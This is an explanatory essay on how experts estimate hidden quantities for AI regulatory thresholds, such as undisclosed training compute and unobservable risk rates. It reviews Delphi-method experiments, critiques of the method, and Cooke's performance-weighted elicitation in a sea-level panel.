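# Expert estimates of undisclosed and unobservable quantities in AI threshold decisions

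## Hidden quantities, thresholds and the people asked to estimate them

Governments and AI companies set thresholds, which are values fixed in advance that give a developer extra duties once an AI system reaches them. The developer may have to notify a regulator, add safeguards or hold the system back. The people who judge whether a system has reached a threshold often have to estimate the relevant number because they cannot see it. The developer may keep it secret, nobody may have measured it, or no single observation may be enough to establish it. Expert elicitation means using a planned procedure to get numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject.

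An outsider who wants to know whether one of Anthropic's Claude models took more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train may have to estimate it. Anthropic had described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation when it backed a Californian AI bill. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had put the company's Opus 4.x models at about 3 × 10^26, based partly on the profit it probably made on running them and on how fully it used its chips. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov redid the estimate with half as many chips and concluded that some Opus models were probably below 10^26, but he still had to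 guess which ones because McCandlish had said only "most".

### What would count as being right

A hidden parameter is a quantity that a decision depends on but that the raters can neither look up nor measure. There are three kinds, which differ in what it would take to show that an estimate was good.

Training compute is a *withheld fact*, meaning that someone knows it but has not published it. AI companies usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that labs rarely share their training curves either. An estimate of a withheld fact substitutes for a document, and anyone who obtains the document can check the estimate. Some regulators can demand such documents. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require them from providers of general-purpose models, and its AI Office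 sent the first such requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

Estimators also have to agree on what to count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They would count only the large initial training run, whereas a recital of the AI Act also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, but it added 14% in one of the largest cases they knew of. The difference hardly matters for a model far from the threshold, but if a model is close to it, two raters could both be right about the hardware used and still disagree about whether the model crosses the threshold.

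An *unmeasured quantity* is one that nobody knows yet but that a study could measure. The standard example is uplift, the increase in what a person or group can do with an AI system's help. A researcher could measure it by giving the system to a randomly chosen half of the participants and comparing their results with those of the other half. A good estimate comes close to what a well-run study would find. But a study of graduate students using one model on one task measures uplift for those students, that model and that task. If the rater was thinking of novices, or of last year's model, the estimate can differ from the result without anyone having made an error, so the organisers have to describe the imagined study before they ask for an estimate.

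The third kind is the *unobservable rate*, such as the yearly probability of a rare catastrophe under stated assumptions. Suppose one expert puts that probability at 1% and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 90% if the first is right and 99% if the second is, so such a decade would barely favour either of them. A catastrophe in the third year would favour the first expert more strongly, but it would not refute the second, who never called the event impossible. The remaining tests are indirect, and an estimate can pass all of them and still be wrong by a factor of ten. One can check whether the expert's probabilities are consistent with each other, whether the rate can be broken into steps that someone can study separately, and how well the same expert did on questions whose answers are now known.

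### Thresholds on compute, capability and risk

Which of these problems a rater faces depends largely on the kind of threshold. AI rules and company policies use three.

A *training compute threshold* is a number of operations. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, roughly a thousand such chips would take a year to perform 10^25. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before release and outside parties such as cloud providers can check it. They also call it a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause.

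A proxy can rank models in the wrong order. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan's reply, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), compared two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but a worse score on an index of general capability (137 against 149), so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first.

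A *capability threshold* describes something that a system can do. Such thresholds are the most common type for biological risks, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. On 1 September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its model Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous abilities to safeguards (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at that level. A model meets the threshold if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-protected systems without a human directing each step. A rater must estimate what the model would do in untested conditions, and decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes one "well-protected". Outsiders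 have a further difficulty because the company may hold test results that it has not released.

A *risk threshold* is a limit on harm itself. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends stating it as probability times severity per unit of time, for example less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that such limits are common in the nuclear, maritime, aviation and space industries. AI companies mostly have not set them. xAI comes closest, defining catastrophic misuse in terms of expected deaths and economic damage, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). A more typical developer promises not to tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but never defines the phrase, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks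 down its framework for this. When a developer does supply a number, the rater has to estimate a rate that cannot be observed.

Experts support capability and risk thresholds more strongly than training compute thresholds. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to take a survey in the autumn of 2024, and 166 of them rated statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support averaged 1.13 for capability thresholds and 1.07 for risk thresholds, but only 0.28, close to indifference, for training compute thresholds. Opinions on that last statement varied more than on any of the other 97. Respondents largely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). Some of the division was between sectors. People in the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else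 leaned towards it (0.79).

These preferences are in tension. The most popular statement in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and compute is the easiest of the three to verify. Respondents also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44), but they still wanted risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22). The average for a strict rule barring any system above a risk threshold was 0.00. Most of the invitations went to an expert network of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and Schuett and colleagues concede that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The averages are therefore better evidence of which thresholds such people prefer than of whether they would choose thresholds at all.

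### From a best guess to a probability

A best guess is the simplest estimate to ask a rater for, but on its own it is a poor basis for a threshold decision because it does not show how far off the rater might be. Organisers therefore often ask for three numbers: the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. In the rater's view, the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the 5th percentile, an equal chance of lying above or below the 50th percentile, and a 5% chance of lying above the 95th. The 50th percentile, or median, is used here as the best guess. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is the rater's 90% interval.

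We can use these numbers to calculate the exceedance probability, which is the probability that the hidden parameter is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and three raters all give 6 × 10^25 FLOP as their best guess for a model's training compute.

| Rater | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Probability of being above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 2% |
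| B | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 22% |
| C | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 | 36% |

The last column rests on an assumption, that each rater's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With $m$ for the median, $q_{95}$ for the 95th percentile, $T$ for the threshold and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the formula is

$$P(X > T) = 1 - \Phi\left(1.645 \times \frac{\ln(T/m)}{\ln(q_{95}/m)}\right)$$

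Even without the assumption about the curve's shape, B's exceedance probability must be between 5% and 50%, because B's threshold lies between the median and the 95th percentile.

All three raters would say that the model is probably below the threshold. Whether to scrutinise it anyway depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If overlooking a model above the threshold is more than about three and a half times as bad as scrutinising one below it, B's 22% is reason enough to scrutinise, while A's 2% would justify it only at a much higher ratio. Whoever sets the policy should decide that ratio, and a rater's knowledge of chips doesn't help with the decision.

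The result now depends on whether A's narrow interval is justified. A rater is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so over many questions their 90% intervals should contain the truth about 90% of the time. A rater whose intervals contain it less often is overconfident. Suppose A's past 90% intervals contained the truth only half the time. If A's curve is widened until the stated interval holds 50% of the probability, the chance of being above the threshold rises from 2% to about 20%. A single question can't show that a rater is overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated rater's 90% intervals miss one time in ten. Experts also need to be informative, and a rater can be well calibrated while giving intervals too wide to be useful.

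Pooling means combining several raters' estimates into one. The median of the three best guesses above is 6 × 10^25, which shows none of the difference between A and C. Averaging the raters' three probability distributions with equal weights gives a 20% chance that the model is above the threshold.

### Agreement and shared errors

Raters A, B and C agree perfectly on the best guess, but this shows only that their answers match and is no evidence that the guess is right. Judging its accuracy would require comparing it with the true value, which nobody in the room can check for a hidden parameter.

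Outsiders who estimate the same undisclosed quantity seldom work independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. They read the same leaks and news reports, and borrow each other's assumptions about how efficiently a company uses its chips. If one of those assumptions is wrong, it pushes all the estimates in the same direction. McCandlish complained of this kind of error, saying that outsiders had *generally* overestimated the compute behind Claude. Independent mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the true figure.

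The cost of shared sources is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let each of $n$ raters have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the errors of any two raters have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With ten independent raters, the variance of the average is a tenth of one rater's variance, $\sigma^2$. With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 it is 55%, so the average is less precise than that of two independent raters, and would remain so even with a thousand more raters. The expected variance of the answers around their own average is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. A higher correlation therefore brings the answers closer together while making their average less precise, so a panel can look most certain when having more raters has improved its estimate least.

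Discussion among the raters raises the same difficulty. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends that AI developers use the Delphi procedure, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and revise. A second round may spread a good argument that only one expert had thought of, or it may spread a mistake. Either would bring the answers closer together, so closer agreement doesn't show that the estimates have improved.

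## The RAND bombing study and the tests of the Delphi procedure

The Delphi procedure began in the early 1950s, when Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the American research organisation RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple US arms production. Nobody could check the experts' estimates. The report on the experiment stayed secret for ten years, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the experiment publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* and gave its aim as the most reliable consensus that a group of experts could provide.

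According to *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* (Mukherjee, 2017), the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in the physical vulnerability of targets, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They estimated how many 20-kiloton bombs, roughly the size of those dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, would reduce US munitions output to a quarter of its level. The organisers supplied production figures, budgets and the locations of targets. The experts answered anonymously in five rounds, about a week apart, and saw a summary of the group's previous answers before each new round.

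The answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs in the first round, with a median of 200, and from 167 to 360 by the fifth, with a median of 276. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

Neither median could be tested without a war, so the study can't show whether 276 was a better answer than 200. Whoever started at 5,000 cut their answer by a factor of at least 13, and whoever started at 50 more than tripled theirs. They may have learned from the others, or they may have disliked being far from everyone else. Mukherjee adds that the experts could have talked to each other in the weeks between rounds, and that they could all have settled on a wrong number.

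### The steps and their purposes

RAND's researchers kept changing the design. Daye (2018), who studied the original reports and RAND's archives, found continuous changes over the method's first two decades. The classical version, as Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe it, goes like this:

1. The organisers ask the experts which issues matter and turn the replies into a questionnaire. Most later studies skip this step and start with fixed questions.
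2. Each expert answers the questionnaire privately.
3. The organisers send everyone the median and the quartiles, the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers, without saying who gave which answer.
4. The experts answer again. Those outside the middle half may have to explain why, and the organisers circulate their reasons anonymously.
5. The rounds continue until the answers are fairly stable. The mean or median of the last round is the group's answer.

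Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, used four questionnaires and invited anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the responses to defend or reconsider it.

Each feature is meant to remove a particular fault of meetings. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, points out that whoever talks most has a strong influence on a group's opinion, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Anonymity weakens that influence. Much of what people say in meetings serves their own interests or the group's and has no bearing on the problem. Dalkey called this "noise", and controlled feedback reduces it because the organisers decide what passes between the experts. The statistical summary eases the pressure to conform, since a group can report a median without agreeing, and every member's answer counts towards it. Several rounds let people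 change their minds, which Rowe and Wright think is easier when no colleague can see them do it.

Anonymity also has a drawback. In the bombing study, an economist who saw an unusually high answer could not tell whether it came from the vulnerability specialist or another economist, unless this was clear from the reasons given.

### What averaging already achieves

Any test of Delphi needs something to compare it with, and the obvious candidate is the average of the experts' first, separate answers. It is harder to beat than it looks. Suppose the truth lies above the median. Then everyone at or below the median, which is at least half the group, is at least as far from the truth as the median is. The same argument works in the other direction, so the median is always at least as good as half the group. Dalkey gives a similar guarantee for the mean. If the answers are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and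 the truth is $T$, then

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - T\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - T|$$

The error of the mean is never larger than the average error of the members. Both results hold even if the experts know nothing. They show only that averaging is at least as safe as picking one expert at random. The best expert might still do much better, and the whole group might be wrong by a factor of ten.

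Dalkey measured how much larger groups help in practice. He formed artificial groups of different sizes by drawing at random from students' answers to factual questions, and computed the error of each group's median. The average error fell substantially as the groups grew and was still falling at 29 members, the largest size he tried. The medians of two separate groups also resembled each other more as the groups grew.

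Rowe and Wright cite two comparisons of real panels of different sizes, one with 5, 7, 9 and 11 people and the other with 3, 7 and 11. Neither found a clear difference in accuracy. This is compatible with the gains found using artificial groups, because averaging over many such groups can reveal gains that a few real panels would be too noisy to show. Rowe and Wright recommend between 5 and 20 experts.

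### The almanac experiments

The answers in Dalkey's artificial groups came from experiments that RAND ran in 1968 to test whether Delphi's rounds improve on averaging alone. The participants, paid students mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers but could estimate them from other things they knew, and the experimenters could look the answers up. A typical session had 20 questions, and between rounds the students saw the median and quartiles of the previous answers.

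Two students' first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Dalkey therefore measured error as the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio of the answer to the true value, so that guessing half the true number counts as the same size of error as guessing double.

The table shows how the group's answer changed in several of the experiments. All but the first row come from single sessions of 20 questions.

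| What happened between the two answers | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback of median and quartiles, eleven groups together | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| A day's wait, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Feedback, in the control group for that session | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Half an hour's wait, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Discussion in groups of two or three, after a round of feedback | 9 | 3 | 8 |

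The first row shows the main result. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time, and in all eleven groups it improved at least as often as it got worse. Dalkey considered this enough to presume that the procedure was useful, but he called the improvement "not particularly impressive".

He concluded from the rows without feedback that merely thinking again does not help, so the feedback must have produced the gain. The evidence for this is thin. Of the 20 questions, answers improved on eight and got worse on five with feedback, compared with nine and nine without it. When the group that had waited a day got feedback before its third answer, it improved on six questions and got worse on six. The group that had waited half an hour improved on nine and got worse on five. According to Rowe and Wright, later studies that compared Delphi panels with people who simply answered again suggested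 that feedback was superfluous or even harmful.

Delphi's advantage over open discussion was also modest in these experiments. Ten graduate students split into two groups of five, and each group answered half the questions by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times out of 20, which could easily be chance. A separate study by Campbell, which Dalkey cites, had students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13, and forecasts by students who worked however they liked were more accurate on 2. When the Delphi groups then met to agree on an answer, discussion made seven of nine forecasts worse. But the students who had not used Delphi improved six of their nine forecasts by discussing them, so discussion doesn't always make forecasts worse.

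### How a panel narrows without improving

In Dalkey's experiments, the answers converged much more than they moved towards the truth. A made-up panel shows how this can happen. Five experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 400, and the decision depends on whether it exceeds 300. After each round, every expert sees the median and moves their estimate halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale.

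| Round | Answers | Highest divided by lowest | Answers above 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 120, 200, 900, 5,000 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 100, 155, 200, 424, 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 141, 176, 200, 291, 447 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 168, 188, 200, 241, 299 | 1.8 | 0 |

The median stays at 200 throughout, half the true value. It would change only if an expert crossed it, and experts can move towards it without doing so. Two of the five experts put the quantity above the threshold in the first round, but none do in the fourth, when the true value lies outside the panel's whole range. The only information the experts have received about the quantity is each other's guesses.

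Real panels do better than this because some people move more than others. Dalkey divided the students into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. Let $h$ be the share of holdouts, and let $H$ and $S$ be the average answers of the holdouts and the swingers on a logarithmic scale. The group's average is then $hH + (1-h)S$. If the swingers move a fraction $c$ of the way towards it, the group's average shifts by

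$$c\,h(1-h)(H-S)$$

In the formula, the shift is always towards the holdouts, whether or not they are right. Feedback therefore helps if the people who stand firm tend to be closer to the truth, as Dalkey's holdouts were on average. If a panel's most stubborn member were also its most mistaken, feedback would move the panel the wrong way.

The mechanism explains only part of the gain Dalkey observed. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the true answer changed their answers more, so the changes also brought in extra knowledge. Dalkey described a "pull of the median" and a weaker pull of the true answer, but he could not explain the second.

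The narrowing also makes the spread of the answers a worse guide to their accuracy. In the first round, the group's average error grew in proportion to the spread. In the second round, the error was larger for a given spread, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". Anyone who reads a Delphi panel's final range as its uncertainty will therefore tend to be overconfident. If the range falls entirely on one side of a threshold, they may wrongly treat the matter as settled.

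Asking each expert for a range as well as a best guess reduces this problem. In two experiments, Dalkey's students gave their own quartiles for each question. He added up the resulting probability distributions, and the combined distribution was on average three times as wide as the spread of the best guesses. Tripling the spread brought it roughly into line with the errors the other groups had made. The students evidently knew they might be far off, which their best guesses alone did not show.

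It is less clear that asking for ranges makes the best guess itself more accurate. Dalkey saw signs that it did, but *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) repeated the comparison with eight groups of about 20 people making short-range predictions and found no significant difference.

### Exchanging reasons instead of numbers

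Dalkey found no benefit from circulating reasons, although the classical procedure asks for them. Reasons should be more useful than a median, which shows experts where the others stand but gives them no way of judging whether the others are right. In one experiment, students whose answers fell outside the middle half wrote down their reasons, and the organisers circulated a summary. The group's estimates were no more accurate than those of a control group that saw only numbers.

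In a later experiment, Rowe and Wright found the opposite. One group of participants answered again without feedback, another saw means and medians, and a third saw the other participants' reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most in the third group. Its members changed their forecasts less readily than the others did, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. The people who saw averages made larger changes, which did not tend to improve their forecasts.

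The most likely explanation for the conflict is the content of the reasons. Dalkey's students had only general knowledge to draw on, and he noted that no experiment had fed back hard information, only more opinion. If nobody in a group knows how many telephones Africa had, their reasons are mostly guesses too. Reasons are more useful when one expert has a fact that the others lack, because they can show the others that an outlying answer has a basis. If the others saw only the median, that expert would just look eccentric. In the bombing study, the vulnerability specialist might have known how quickly a damaged factory can resume production. Sharing that fact could have improved the other six estimates, while the specialist's number alone would barely have moved the median.

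Other results fit this account. Rowe and Wright discuss a 1990 study in which everyone on the panel had the same information and Delphi did no better than averaging. They remark that Delphi had no basis for improving the estimates. In an earlier study by Jolson and Rossow, naval personnel and staff of a computing company became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on other questions.

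Rowe and Wright recommend circulating reasons from the whole panel along with the average. Two experts can give the same number for different reasons, and if only the outliers explain their estimates, the panel may not learn of the difference. Rowe and Wright call this advice tentative because no study had compared sharing everyone's reasons with sharing only the outliers'.

Experts can also exchange reasons by talking before they each give a final private answer. The IDEA protocol, which a panel on AI-assisted ransomware used, takes a similar approach. The Nominal Group Technique, an older procedure of this type, did better than Delphi in two of the studies that Rowe and Wright list, worse in one and about the same in three.

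### The count of studies

The fullest tally of Delphi's results is in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than open discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures.

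The twelve-to-two count is weaker evidence than it sounds. In their later account, Rowe and Wright report that only five of the twelve studies found a significant increase in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin that could have been due to chance. The remaining two found an advantage only under some conditions. In one, accuracy rose for predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. The count also gives tiny gains the same weight as large ones.

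Another problem is that many of the studies compared a panel's last round with its own first round. This keeps the people the same, but it can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of answering twice. Separating them requires a group that answers again without feedback, and feedback looked unnecessary in comparisons with such groups.

The evidence that Delphi outperforms open discussion rests on fewer studies, but the practical case for using it instead of open discussion is stronger. A committee that must agree on one number can easily adopt its most forceful member's estimate. Delphi at least includes everyone's answer in the result, and if the organisers publish the first round as well as the last, readers can see how much the participants disagreed at the start.

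### Sackman's attack and the problem of choosing experts

Six years after Dalkey's experiments, RAND published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a severe critique of the method it had invented. Sackman judged Delphi by the standards of social experiments and test design. He concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice", and that rigorous questionnaire methods should replace it for everything except informal exercises. In the book version, *Delphi Critique*, he charged that organisers had no systematic way of defining or sampling experts, whose opinions were in most cases indistinguishable from those of laymen. He also charged that organisers presented raw opinion as systematic prediction, and that the consensus they obtained was the product of group suggestion.

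Dalkey's experiments had already tested the procedure by then, but with students answering almanac questions, while companies and public agencies were using it with experts to make long-range forecasts. In 1969 Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred such applications were finished, under way or planned. Sackman was right that there was almost no evidence validating those applications.

Rowe and Wright (1996) acknowledged that much of the criticism concerned the shortage of evidence and the poor conduct of the early studies. The studies they later collected partly answer this criticism, since they show that Delphi usually does no harm and often helps a little on questions with checkable answers. They don't fully answer the complaint about validation, because most of the panellists were again students and most of the procedures were simplified. Rowe and Wright concede that, on a harsh reading,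 the studies tested different techniques under one name. Dalkey's results support the charge of group suggestion when the feedback is only numerical. Rowe and Wright also suspect that such feedback creates the pressure that Delphi was supposed to remove.

The complaint about experts is the hardest to answer for a hidden quantity, because the organisers can't tell who is good at estimating something nobody knows. Asking the experts to rate themselves is not much help. Dalkey had his students rate their own confidence or competence, and the subgroup with the highest ratings was never more accurate than the whole group. Groups did make smaller errors on questions where their average confidence was higher, so self-ratings can suggest which of a panel's answers to distrust. Dalkey and Brown found that this relationship was stronger for short-range predictions than for almanac questions.

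Rowe and Wright advise giving every expert the same weight, because a usable record of past performance rarely exists. They do cite one study (Larreché and Moinpour, 1983) in which averaging only the estimates of the people who did best on an external measure of expertise improved accuracy, while choosing people by their own confidence did not. For a quantity that no one can look up, an external measure has to come from other questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't.

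## The ice-sheet panel and weighting experts by test questions

Coastal planners need to know how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea by 2100, and nobody can check an estimate before then. In 2018 a research team asked 22 glaciologists for estimates and set them 16 calibration questions, whose answers the team knew or would learn but the experts did not know. The team gave more weight to the estimates of experts who did better on those questions. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes the method and the results.

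### What the experts estimated

Thirteen of the experts met in Washington and nine near London, each group for two days. Ice sheets affect sea level through accumulation (snowfall adds ice and lowers the sea), runoff (meltwater flows off the surface) and discharge (glaciers carry ice into the ocean). The experts estimated each process for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They did so for two temperature paths, one levelling off in 2100 at 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and the other at 5 °C. For each of the resulting 72 quantities, they gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Because the organisers fixed the temperatures, the glaciologists did not have to guess how much the world would warm.

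Unlike in Delphi, the experts discussed the questions as a group. They answered privately and saw preliminary pooled results on the second day, when they could revise their answers. Bamber and colleagues report that few changed anything, so the range of answers had little chance to narrow as it did among Dalkey's students.

The specialists had two days to ask what the questions meant, but they did not all interpret them the same way. One European had a different conception of the three processes, and one American misunderstood the baseline. The organisers dropped both sets of answers, leaving 20 experts. Four of the original 22 had counted all the ice that glaciers discharge, including ice that already displaces seawater and so does not raise sea level. One of those four carried a lot of weight in the final result, and the organisers used an ice-sheet model to correct that expert's figures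 for Antarctica.

The performance-weighted estimates of the three ice sheets' combined contribution, in centimetres since 2000, were as follows.

| Warming and year | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C, 2100 | 3 | 26 | 81 |
| 5 °C, 2100 | 7 | 51 | 178 |
| 2 °C, 2200 | 5 | 72 | 231 |
| 5 °C, 2200 | 5 | 130 | 750 |

The upper tails are long, which Bamber and colleagues attribute to the experts' belief that strong warming could set off instabilities in the ice. These tails matter most to a planner concerned with a threshold. With the other causes of sea-level rise included, the 5 °C path gives a median of 111 cm by 2100, an 83rd percentile of 174 cm and a 95th percentile of 238 cm. The probability of exceeding two metres is therefore between 5% and 17%. A reader shown only the range from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate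 Change had reported in its previous assessment, would not learn that two metres was a serious possibility.

The tails also depend on whether bad outcomes occur together. The organisers asked, for example, how likely Greenland's runoff was to exceed its 95th percentile if its discharge did. If the two were independent, the answer would be 5%, but several experts gave much higher figures. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke reanalysed the answers for 5 °C of warming in 2100 in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024). The ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise had a 1% chance of exceeding 2 metres if the processes were independent, and a 1% chance of exceeding about 2.6 metres with the dependence the experts described.

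### Cooke's classical model

The weights came from the classical model, developed in the 1980s by the mathematician Roger Cooke, who co-wrote the paper. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and measures how well the data fit.

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins: below the 5th percentile, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into these bins in shares of $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$ over many questions. Let $s_1, \dots, s_4$ be the shares observed over $N$ calibration questions. The relative entropy between the two sets of shares measures how far apart they are:

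$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. If the expert really is well calibrated and the questions are independent, $2N \cdot I(s,p)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \cdot I(s,p)\right)$$

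With 20 questions, the ideal result is 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four bins. The statistic is then 0 and the score is 1. Suppose instead that each bin receives 5. The relative entropy is

$$2 \times 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.05} + 2 \times 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.45} \approx 0.511$$

Multiplying by 40 gives a statistic of about 20.4 and a score near 0.0001. The table fills in the steps between these two cases.

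| True values in the four bins | Inside the 90% interval | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 18 of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 of 20 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 14 of 20 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 of 20 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

The score also falls if an expert's best guesses are mostly too high or mostly too low. If the bins hold 1, 16, 2 and 1 true values, the 90% intervals contain 18 of the 20 true values, as they should, but the best guess is too high on 17 of the 20 questions, and the score is 0.006.

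An expert could score well on calibration with very wide intervals, so the model has a second measure, information. For each question the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_i$ is the fraction of that range that lies in an expert's bin $i$, the expert's information on the question is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

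and the information score is the average over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert with percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one with percentiles of 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off $\alpha$. Below the cut-off the weight is zero. For expert $e$,

$$w_e = \frac{C_e I_e \,\mathbf{1}[C_e \ge \alpha]}{\sum_j C_j I_j \,\mathbf{1}[C_j \ge \alpha]}$$

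where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The cut-off makes honesty the best policy. With it, experts who want as much weight as possible can do no better in the long run than to state the percentiles they believe. The theory requires some cut-off but does not determine its value.

The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles would be easier but can produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 10 and another's from 90 to 100, the averaged percentiles run from 45 to 55. After two critics of an earlier ice-sheet panel proposed another way of combining its answers, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, defended averaging the distributions. They tried averaging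 percentiles on 33 panels, and the pooled answer failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of them.

### The weights in the ice-sheet panel

Twelve of the 20 experts scored below the panel's cut-off of 0.01 and received no weight. *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise*, by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, lists the scores, the lowest of which was about 0.00000001. The experts who failed gave narrower intervals than those who passed, with an average information score of 1.95 against 1.47, so they probably failed because they were overconfident.

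Two experts together received 58% of the weight. Expert 3 had the best calibration score, 0.52, and an information score of 0.95. Expert 14 was slightly less well calibrated (0.40) but more informative (1.32), and so received 30% of the weight to Expert 3's 28%. Calibration matters much more than information in most comparisons, because calibration scores on this panel varied by a factor of more than ten million and information scores by a factor of less than three.

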